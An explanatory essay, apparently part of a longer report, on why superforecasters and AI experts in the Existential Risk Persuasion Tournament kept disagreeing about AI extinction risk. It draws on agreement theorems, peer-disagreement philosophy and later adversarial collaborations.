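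## Why did months of argument change so few forecasts?

Participants may have had good reasons to keep their forecasts, since they started from different assumptions about how the world works and heard few new facts. Karger and colleagues instead favor the explanation that people look for evidence supporting their own views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. Both explanations fit most of the results, and the XPT's design makes them hard to separate. Participants probably also deferred to their own group, but that alone can't explain the deadlock.

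### Why lasting disagreement is a puzzle

FRI's report on the XPT called the lack of convergence its most puzzling scientific question. The puzzle comes from a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities, and each updates them by Bayes' rule using private information. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means each person knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

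For example, a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Ruth and Omar for the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. The dealer tells Ruth only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4), and tells Omar only whether it is a 4. Both know these rules. The card is a 1. Ruth knows that it is a 1 or 2, so she says 50%, while Omar knows only that it is a 1, 2 or 3, so he says one in three.

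Omar and Ruth disagree even though each could have worked out the other's answer in advance. The theorem allows this because their answers are not yet common knowledge. As far as Omar knows, the card could be a 3, in which case Ruth would think that it might be a 4 and that Omar might be certain.

Ruth and Omar soon agree once they say their figures aloud. Ruth learns from Omar's answer that the card is not a 4. If she had the upper pair, she would now know it was a 3 and say 0%. She says 50% again, so Omar learns that it is a 1 or a 2 and moves to 50% as well. The economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges always end in agreement when the number of possible situations is finite. Ruth and Omar agreed without giving any reasons, whereas the XPT's participants explained their answers at length and still disagreed.

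### Which of the theorem's conditions failed

Participants could see many of each other's forecasts, but FRI paid nothing for long-run forecasts, so they could not be sure that everyone had reported a considered opinion. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 how far people's probabilities can differ when they are only approximately common knowledge. If everyone is at least *p* sure of what those probabilities are, at least *p* sure that everyone else is, and so on, the probabilities can differ by no more than 2(1 − *p*).

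This limit is in percentage points, so it only weakly constrains disagreement about rare events. It rules out the XPT's final gap of 2.62 points only if *p* is above 98.7%. The 2023 study ended with a gap of 19.88 points, which the limit rules out if *p* is above about 90%. Slight doubts about other people's sincerity could therefore explain the XPT's gap in principle, but explaining the 2023 gap would require larger doubts among people who had talked on video calls.

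Aumann's model assumes that people reason perfectly. They already know everything that follows from their information, so an argument can't teach them anything. Real forecasters overlook implications and sometimes give inconsistent answers, so they should be easier to move by argument than the people in Aumann's model, but they may also misjudge what they hear.

Aumann's condition that people start with the same probabilities failed most clearly. Ziv Hellman proved in 2013 that people whose starting probabilities are close must end up close, but the XPT's participants started far apart. Betting is another sign that people start from different probabilities. Two people with the same starting probabilities can't have common knowledge that a bet between them favors both. When Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on the end of the world, each presumably knew that the other also expected to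 benefit. If both were betting for profit, they either started from different probabilities or were not reasoning as Aumann assumed.

People who start with different forecasts can still disagree after reading all the evidence in the same way. Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction at 3% and another at 0.38%, and both see evidence that they think should double the odds. They move to 5.8% and 0.76%, and the ratio between their odds is still about eight. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will agree after enough tosses, but extinction can happen only once, so forecasters can't resolve their differences by watching repeated outcomes.

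### Should an equally able opponent change your mind?

Philosophers ask what a person should do on learning that someone equally well informed and equally capable disagrees. In an example from David Christensen (2007), two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. It seems wrong for either to stay as confident as before. Christensen and others hold the "conciliatory" view that each should move toward the other's opinion. Adam Elga defended a strong version in 2007, in which each person gives the other's opinion as much weight as their own.

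In 2005, Thomas Kelly argued for a "steadfast" view, in which the person who judged the evidence correctly may keep their view despite the disagreement. If one friend did the sum correctly, the numbers on the bill support that answer, and the other friend's mistake does not weaken the reasoning behind it. Kelly later took a middle position, in which both the original evidence and the other person's opinion count. The difficulty with the steadfast view is that the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure of being right.

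Measured by a plain average, the AI experts in the XPT moved about as far as Elga's view recommends. The experts' median forecast for AI extinction started at 6% and the superforecasters' at 0.5%, which average 3.25%. The experts finished at 3%, while the superforecasters moved away from the average, to 0.38%. In log-odds, the experts moved about 57% of the way to the midpoint, which is still a substantial shift. But 51% of experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts' median could have halved without many of them lowering their forecasts.

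Superforecasters who didn't change their forecasts could reply that the experts were less skilled at forecasting, and experts could reply that the superforecasters knew less about AI. Elga accepted this kind of reply on complex subjects, where people who disagree about the main question usually disagree about many related ones too. Each person's own views on those related questions then give them reason to consider the other less reliable.

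The Forecasting Research Institute later found that the groups were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, which makes it harder for either to dismiss the other's general competence. Participants didn't have that result in 2022, and it doesn't cover forecasts of extinction.

### The case for staying put

Participants already knew that others disagreed with them. The XPT's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, so a superforecaster learned little from finding that an expert was worried. A reasonable person has already allowed for the disagreement they expect, and should change their forecast only if the other side turns out to be more numerous, better informed or more persuasive than expected.

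The superforecasters changed their forecasts less than the experts did, although Scott Alexander suspected that they were new to the case for AI extinction. If familiarity with the arguments was the main reason for the deadlock, people new to them should have changed their forecasts most. The superforecasters may have known the case better than Alexander thought, or they may have heard it for the first time and found it weak. The experts may also have had more to learn, if they had rarely met careful skeptics before.

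New facts seem to have moved people more than arguments did. In the 2023 study, for example, when concerned participants lowered a forecast, the most common reason was recent news. People who respond to evidence would behave this way, because an argument built on facts both sides already know gives them little new information.

Poor discussion is another possible reason. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that some XPT conversations felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand", though others were excellent. One participant later said that effort had faded by the time the two groups met, because everyone had been working for months and the organizers no longer required people to post. But the 2023 study, which had better discussions, left the two sides almost as far apart. Karger sees no evidence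 that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours, though nobody has tried that.

Karger and his colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement in the 2023 study. Karger thinks the study counts against two of them, poor engagement and different expectations about the next few years, and supports the other two, different expectations about the long run and different worldviews. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from cases in which a more capable species displaced others.

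Both starting points come from real history, but they lead to very different forecasts. Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in *n* trials is 1/(*n* + 2), which gives about 0.05% per century. Someone who instead compares AI to the arrival of a more capable species, and thinks one in four such arrivals wipes out the species already there, would start at 25%. The two people could agree on the facts of both histories and still disagree about which applies to AI.

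If the cause is a general worldview, the same people should also disagree about subjects unrelated to AI. Karger's favorite example is whether the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. People who worry about AI might be more likely to think it did, which would suggest they see the world as fragile in general. In 2024 Karger still hoped to study this. Even plenty of data may not settle such questions. Thousands of economists have studied why some countries grew faster than others, and they still disagree.

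### Which premises divide people in public debate

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026) offers evidence from outside FRI's studies about where the two sides disagree. It analyzes what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series. Several language models broke each guest's argument into premises, including important ones the guest had left unstated. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments, even if the two speakers had never met.

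The models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and classified 7,526 of them as having contradictory conclusions. They then looked for "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. The table gives averages across pairs. If every type of premise were equally likely to cause conflict, the two columns would match.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
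|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts. Fewer than a fifth are about present facts, even though these are the most common type of premise. The rest are about definitions.

In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could help people recover from a disaster, and whether past success in countering new dangers is relevant when a failure would be final. Four of their other disagreements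 depend on the first of these.

This supports the view that the two sides have different models of how the world works, and that a few more facts about today's AI would not resolve their disagreement. It gives less support to the skeptics' complaint that the case for concern needs an unusually long chain of steps. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. If each premise were independent and had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 54% for a pessimistic conclusion and 56% for an optimistic one.

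Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a study of what they said could miss a conflict over values. Koçak and colleagues answer that their method also infers unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the value premises they found. They also cite the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which months of direct discussion led to a similar conclusion. The method can detect conflicts over values when they exist. In the podcast's debate about AI companions, they found that values and definitions were a larger source of conflict, though that sample was too small to be sure.

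One host chose the podcast's guests, and they were not answering each other. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this is better evidence that the models extracted the arguments correctly than that they correctly judged where two arguments conflict. The analysis also covers only the reasons people gave in public. Someone who settled on a conclusion first and looked for support afterward would probably talk about causes and forecasts too.

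### Do people seek confirmation when nobody can check?

Karger and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were "boundedly rational", meaning that they had limited time and attention and relied on shortcuts, such as searching for evidence that supported what they already believed. They think this shortcut is more tempting on questions about more distant dates, because forecasters will probably never be scored on a question about 2100, whereas a mistake about 2024 may soon embarrass them.

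Two reported results fit this explanation. The participants most convinced of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

An honest difference of opinion can also produce forecasts that are close in the short run and far apart in the long run. Suppose one person expects some measure of AI's power to grow by 30% a year and another expects 40%. Starting from the same level in 2022, their forecasts differ by only 16% in 2024, but by 2100 the second is more than 300 times the first. The gap grows without either person becoming more biased. In the interview, Karger makes a similar point about short-run accuracy, saying that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start.

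The XPT's questions about 2050 and 2100 also differed from its short-run questions in three ways at once. They concerned more distant dates, would not be scored in time to embarrass anyone, and earned participants no money for their own forecasts. A better test would ask everyone about the same date and tell a random half that their answers would never be scored. If the most worried people became more extreme only in that half, the lack of feedback would be the likely cause.

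Overestimating other people's worry can be excusable, because a reasonable person who finds an argument convincing will expect it to convince others too, as Prelec's Bayesian truth serum assumes. This excuse is stronger for predictions made at the start of the tournament than for those made after months of reading other people's forecasts.

Some results count against confirmation-seeking as an explanation. Concerned participants in the 2023 study could have treated the release of GPT-4 as a reason for more alarm, but none raised their forecasts and several lowered them. The AI experts' median forecast in the XPT also fell. Both changes were toward the other side's view, which would not be expected if participants were seeking support for their own.

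### Does predicting others well show better judgment?

In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower forecasts of risk. This could mean that the most worried participants had paid too little attention to people who disagreed with them.

But the link can also arise because people assume others think as they do, and the scale of the score can make the link look much stronger. Suppose two people try to predict the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and each guesses halfway between that figure and their own forecast. Someone who forecast 0.01% guesses 0.195% and misses by less than 0.2 percentage points. Someone who forecast 25% guesses 12.69% and misses by more than 12. If the score depends on the squared error in percentage points, the second person's penalty is over 4,000 times the first's, although both leaned equally toward their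 own forecasts.

The difference nearly disappears on a scale that measures ratios. If each person guesses halfway on that scale, the first person's guess is about 6 times too low and the second's is about 8 times too high. The link would be better evidence of judgment if it also held on this scale, and if people who had predicted others well were also more accurate about AI several years later.

### Could superforecasters be seeking confirmation too?

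Skeptics are at least as safe from embarrassment on distant questions as worried forecasters are. A forecast of 0.38% will look sensible if humanity survives, and no one will be alive to criticize it if humanity doesn't. People who give high forecasts may be teased every year that passes without a disaster. A superforecaster who looked only for reasons to expect normal life to continue would therefore run very little risk of embarrassment.

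Whether the concerned participants were the extreme ones also depends on the scale. At the end of the 2023 study, the highest forecast among them was 55%, and the lowest among the skeptics was 0.0001%. The 55% forecast is much further from the XPT experts' median of 3% in percentage points, but the 0.0001% forecast is further from it in log-odds, by 10.3 units to 3.7. Testing only for unusually high probabilities will miss people who are overconfident that nothing will happen.

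Superforecasters do change their views when feedback arrives. Between 2025 and 2026, those on FRI's LEAP panel raised their expectations of AI's effect on society. If they are reasoning consistently, their forecasts of extinction should also have risen a little, because superforecasters in the XPT thought extinction more likely if AGI arrived. Those forecasts may not have moved, though, if the superforecasters are protecting a belief that nobody can check. Asking the XPT's extinction question again would help to show which is happening.

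### Deference to one's own group

Most people can't check every claim about AI themselves, so they rely partly on people they trust. Someone who can't answer an opponent's argument may reasonably suspect that a more knowledgeable person on their own side could. They may then wait to see whether that person is persuaded. If everyone does this, both groups can keep their forecasts even when many members have heard arguments they can't answer.

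In the 2023 study, some of the most informative questions for each group were about whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The XPT may have strengthened this trust within each group by placing forecasters and experts in separate teams before they met. One participant wondered whether this had made the teams stubborn.

Agreement within a group is weaker evidence than the number of members suggests. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average forecast is only as reliable as that of

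*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

independent people. The XPT had 32 AI experts and 89 superforecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, each group would be worth about two independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.1, the experts would be worth about eight and the superforecasters about nine. The true correlation is unknown, but people who read the same essays or learned the same forecasting habits probably share many errors. So a participant who stayed put because dozens of colleagues agreed may have given their agreement too much weight.

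Deference was far from complete, however. At the end of the 2023 study, the highest forecast among the concerned participants was 23 times the lowest, and among the skeptics it was 20,000 times the lowest. People who copied their own group would have ended up much closer together. To measure deference in the XPT, FRI could check whether forecasts moved toward each group's median during the second stage, when participants talked only to members of their own group.

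## Have other forms of structured disagreement worked better?

Some later exercises have succeeded at narrower tasks than the ones FRI set. A one-hour event at Harvard raised many newcomers' estimates of AI risk, and writers with opposing views of AI's future agreed on a list of near-term predictions and policies. In psychology, two experiments brought rival camps of researchers closer together. None of these exercises brought committed opponents to similar estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity.

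| Exercise | Who took part | What they produced | Before-and-after measure of beliefs | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard event on AI risk, 2026 | 89 audience members | Answers to two short surveys | Yes | The average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Joint statement on AI's future, 2025 | Authors of two opposing accounts | Eleven points of agreement | No | Unknown |
| METR's pilot survey, 2025 | 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters | Forecasts under several assumptions | No | Forecasts of faster AI progress came close under one assumption |
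| Collaboration on political rigidity, 2025 | Psychologists from three schools of thought | Two studies of 6,181 people in total | None reported | The psychologists agreed on the results but not on their meaning |
| Collaboration on minority faces, 2026 | Two camps of researchers | Two experiments | Yes | The camps' confidence in key hypotheses converged |

### An hour with a general audience

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

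Kestin and Soares (2026) report surveys of the audience from before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people, 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded.

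Twenty-nine people in the audience raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. Using the midpoint of each range, the average rose by 0.26 in log-odds in an hour. This was about as large as the change in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, where the concerned group's mean forecast fell by 0.24 over eight weeks. The audience members who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

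| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The reversal among experts is based on only two people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, there would have been a one in four chance that both moved down. The smaller effect among people who already knew the subject well is better supported. Higher starting estimates don't explain it, because Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and the risk estimates people gave before the event.

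We would expect this if people learn little from hearing again an argument they have already weighed. It is also relevant to Scott Alexander's suspicion that the XPT's superforecasters were new to the case for AI extinction. Newcomers at Harvard moved toward the speaker's view in an hour, but the superforecasters did not move toward the experts' view in four months.

The event changed people's views but did not bring them closer together. Afterward, those who had known less about the subject tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more, a difference that had not existed an hour earlier. Kestin raised objections, but no second speaker argued that the risk is low.

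It is also unclear how long the change lasted. People answered the second survey minutes after hearing Soares, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. Their confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity, but being swayed by a fluent speaker would also make people more confident.

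The survey's respondents were told to assume little outside interference with AI companies, so public and government responses to AI could not reassure them. Such responses had reassured several concerned participants in FRI's 2023 study.

### A joint statement by named opponents

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

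That November, the two sides published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had written neither account, drafted the text from conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they thought it represented their views.

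Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides think that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that this will probably not happen before 2029. They expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but think it may still fail in 2029 at simple tasks such as booking a flight on an ordinary website.

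The agreement extends to policy. Both sides consider alignment unsolved and want independent auditors to evaluate advanced models regularly. They would not let today's AI systems control nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. Both also think that rapid AI improvement in secret inside a company would be dangerous, and perhaps catastrophic.

The two sides did not settle whether strong AGI is close. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for its arrival, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also disagreed about how well benchmark scores reflect AI's ability to do real work. On safety, the *AI 2027* side thought that solving alignment would be essential for strong AGI because other ways of controlling it would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor trusted those other methods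 more.

Nobody recorded the authors' beliefs before and after they worked together, so the statement cannot show whether the discussions changed any minds. Since April, the *AI 2027* authors had moved their median dates two to four years later, but they attribute this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

Some of the agreement is also weaker than it looks. Both sides accept that strong AGI in the next decade would not be a normal technology, but this nearly follows from defining it as a cheaper and faster replacement for the best humans. On other points, they agree only that something is "possible" or "may" happen, which someone who thinks it 20% likely and someone who thinks it 80% likely could both accept. If the authors had given a probability for each point, as the XPT's participants did, readers could see how closely they agreed.

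### Why new data may not settle the dispute

The statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen spent two days there looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. FRI had run into the same problem in the XPT, where the most and least worried participants gave similar short-run forecasts.

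*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on what appears to be the same workshop, on using AI to automate AI research. Participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress toward AI far more capable than people and the other expecting slower progress that levels off earlier. Each group could explain away evidence that seemed to favor the other. For example, when AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, one person takes it as a sign of limited intelligence, while another blames poor software that engineers will soon fix.

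A rule from computer science called Amdahl's law shows how both sides can accept the same data. If AI does a share *s* of the research work *k* times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

Suppose AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster. Research then goes 4.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times faster while people do the other 20%. Someone who expects slow progress will think the remaining tasks are different in kind and will stay with people, while someone who expects fast progress will think AI is about to take over most of them. If AI's share reaches 98%, research will go about 34 times faster. Measuring AI's current share accurately would not show which of them is right.

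Participants still wanted better data, including data on how long a task AI can complete, how many examples it needs to learn a new skill, and how far companies' internal models are ahead of those they release. Kapoor and colleagues likewise said they were working together on metrics to show which of their two futures is approaching. Opponents can agree on what to measure more easily than on a probability, because neither has to concede what the measurements will show. Agreeing in advance on what each result would mean is harder. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses why a middle ground between the two accounts is hard to find, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

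### One result that might narrow the gap

A pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with FRI did find a possible result on which two groups' forecasts nearly met. METR describes no discussion between the groups, so the survey tests a choice of question rather than a way of arguing. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Tripling meant that AI would advance as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

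| Median chance that AI progress triples in speed | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 8% | 20% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 18% | 20.5% |

METR concludes that finding out whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of this disagreement. Judging by the median forecasts, this is true only if AI turns out to be able to compete. If it can't, the experts' forecast would probably stay near 20%, because it hardly depends on the answer. The superforecasters' forecast would have to fall, because learning that AI can compete would raise it. For instance, if they thought there was a 25% chance that AI can compete, learning that it can't would lower their forecast from 8% to 4.7%, and the gap between the two groups would grow from 12 percentage points to about 15.

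The groups disagreed much more about what faster progress would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed that progress would become three or ten times faster, but the gap between them remained. These medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, they resemble the XPT's results, in which superforecasters and experts were much closer on the pace of AI than on its dangers.

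The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys involve no team debates either, so they say little about the effects of argument.

### Why opponents can agree on policy

People with very different estimates of the risk may support the same policy if its cost is low enough. Suppose an auditing rule costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the expected saving is $1 trillion × *p*, so the rule is worth its cost to anyone who puts *p* above 0.1%. Someone who puts it at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% should both support the rule.

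If the rule instead cost $20 billion and did no more good, it would be worthwhile only for people who put the risk above 2%, and these two would disagree. The policies in the joint statement are mostly cheaper, such as audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also have benefits that do not depend on extreme risks. The statement does not endorse a halt to AI development, which would have been a much harder test of agreement.

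### Opponents who could run experiments

Psychologists who disagree about how people think can often collect new data, which FRI's participants could not do for outcomes in 2100. Even then, the psychologists may disagree about what the data mean.

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together psychologists who had published evidence for three different views. The first is that conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs than liberals, the second is that the two are about equally rigid, and the third is that people at both political extremes are the most rigid.

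The psychologists first had to agree on what rigidity is. They listed 44 ways that researchers had measured it, rated each one independently and then discussed their ratings. The only measure that satisfied everybody was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. The team then tested possible statements and sources on 2,012 people to find material that did not favor either side.

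In the two main studies, participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read supporting evidence attributed to a university, and rated the statements again. Some saw a claim that favored the left (for example, that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents), and others saw a matching claim that favored the right. A colleague who had not published in support of any of the three views analyzed the data.

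In the first study, liberals raised their ratings by an average of 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the averages were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views also changed their ratings slightly less. Bowes and colleagues agreed on the size and direction of these effects, but accepted that some researchers would see evidence that conservatives are more rigid, while others would consider the differences so small that the two sides are effectively equal.

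The researchers had made this possible by deciding not to agree beforehand on how large a difference would matter. Each could state their own criteria, and some looked for particular effect sizes while others looked for general patterns. The collaboration produced a shared set of facts and a good explanation of why earlier studies had conflicted, but it did not resolve the theoretical dispute.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter in the Linda dispute, has since tried adding AI to the process. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) addressed a dispute about why people overestimate the share of ethnic-minority faces in a display. The two sides disagreed about whether the error grows when the minority in the display is also a minority in the viewer's community.

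Language models extracted each camp's claims from the published debate, helped identify the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers improved the designs and preregistered two experiments. These varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of participants' communities, so the researchers could compare how people from different communities saw the same minority. Participants overestimated the minority's share, especially when that group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

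FRI had hoped for this outcome, but it is weak evidence that the AI tools helped, because Mellers and colleagues did not compare the project with a similar one that did not use the tools. The dispute was also narrow enough for an experiment to resolve it directly.

Other adversarial collaborations have had more mixed results. When Isch and colleagues asked 29 scholars from 13 projects whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results favored their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. These are self-reports from projects that were published or close to it, so the worst failures are probably missing. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

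### What experiments allow that forecasts for 2100 do not

An experiment can produce evidence strong enough to overcome very different starting beliefs. Suppose one camp is 90% confident in a hypothesis and the other is 10% confident, and both accept that a certain result is 100 times as likely if the hypothesis is true. After seeing that result, the first camp should be 99.9% confident and the second 92%. Their odds still differ by the same factor, but for most purposes they now agree. Humanity's survival to 2100, by contrast, would be only very weak evidence for the superforecasters' XPT estimate over the AI experts'.

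Researchers can also repeat an experiment or recruit more people when the first result is unclear. Bowes and colleagues had 6,181 participants, enough to detect effects of about one point on a scale from −100 to 100. But nobody can rerun history up to 2100 to find out whether humanity survived because of good policy, because of luck, or because the danger was never great.

An experiment could isolate one claim in the argument about AI by changing one factor while holding others constant. The events that forecasters predict often bear on several claims at once, and FRI's participants disagreed about whether very fast economic growth would be a good or a bad sign. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether AI systems need less data to learn new tasks as AI research becomes more automated. If they do, that would count against the view that a shortage of real-world data will keep AI's effects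 largely inside AI companies. A skeptic could accept that result and still give extinction a low probability, because it would not show that such systems would try to harm people or be able to kill nearly everyone.
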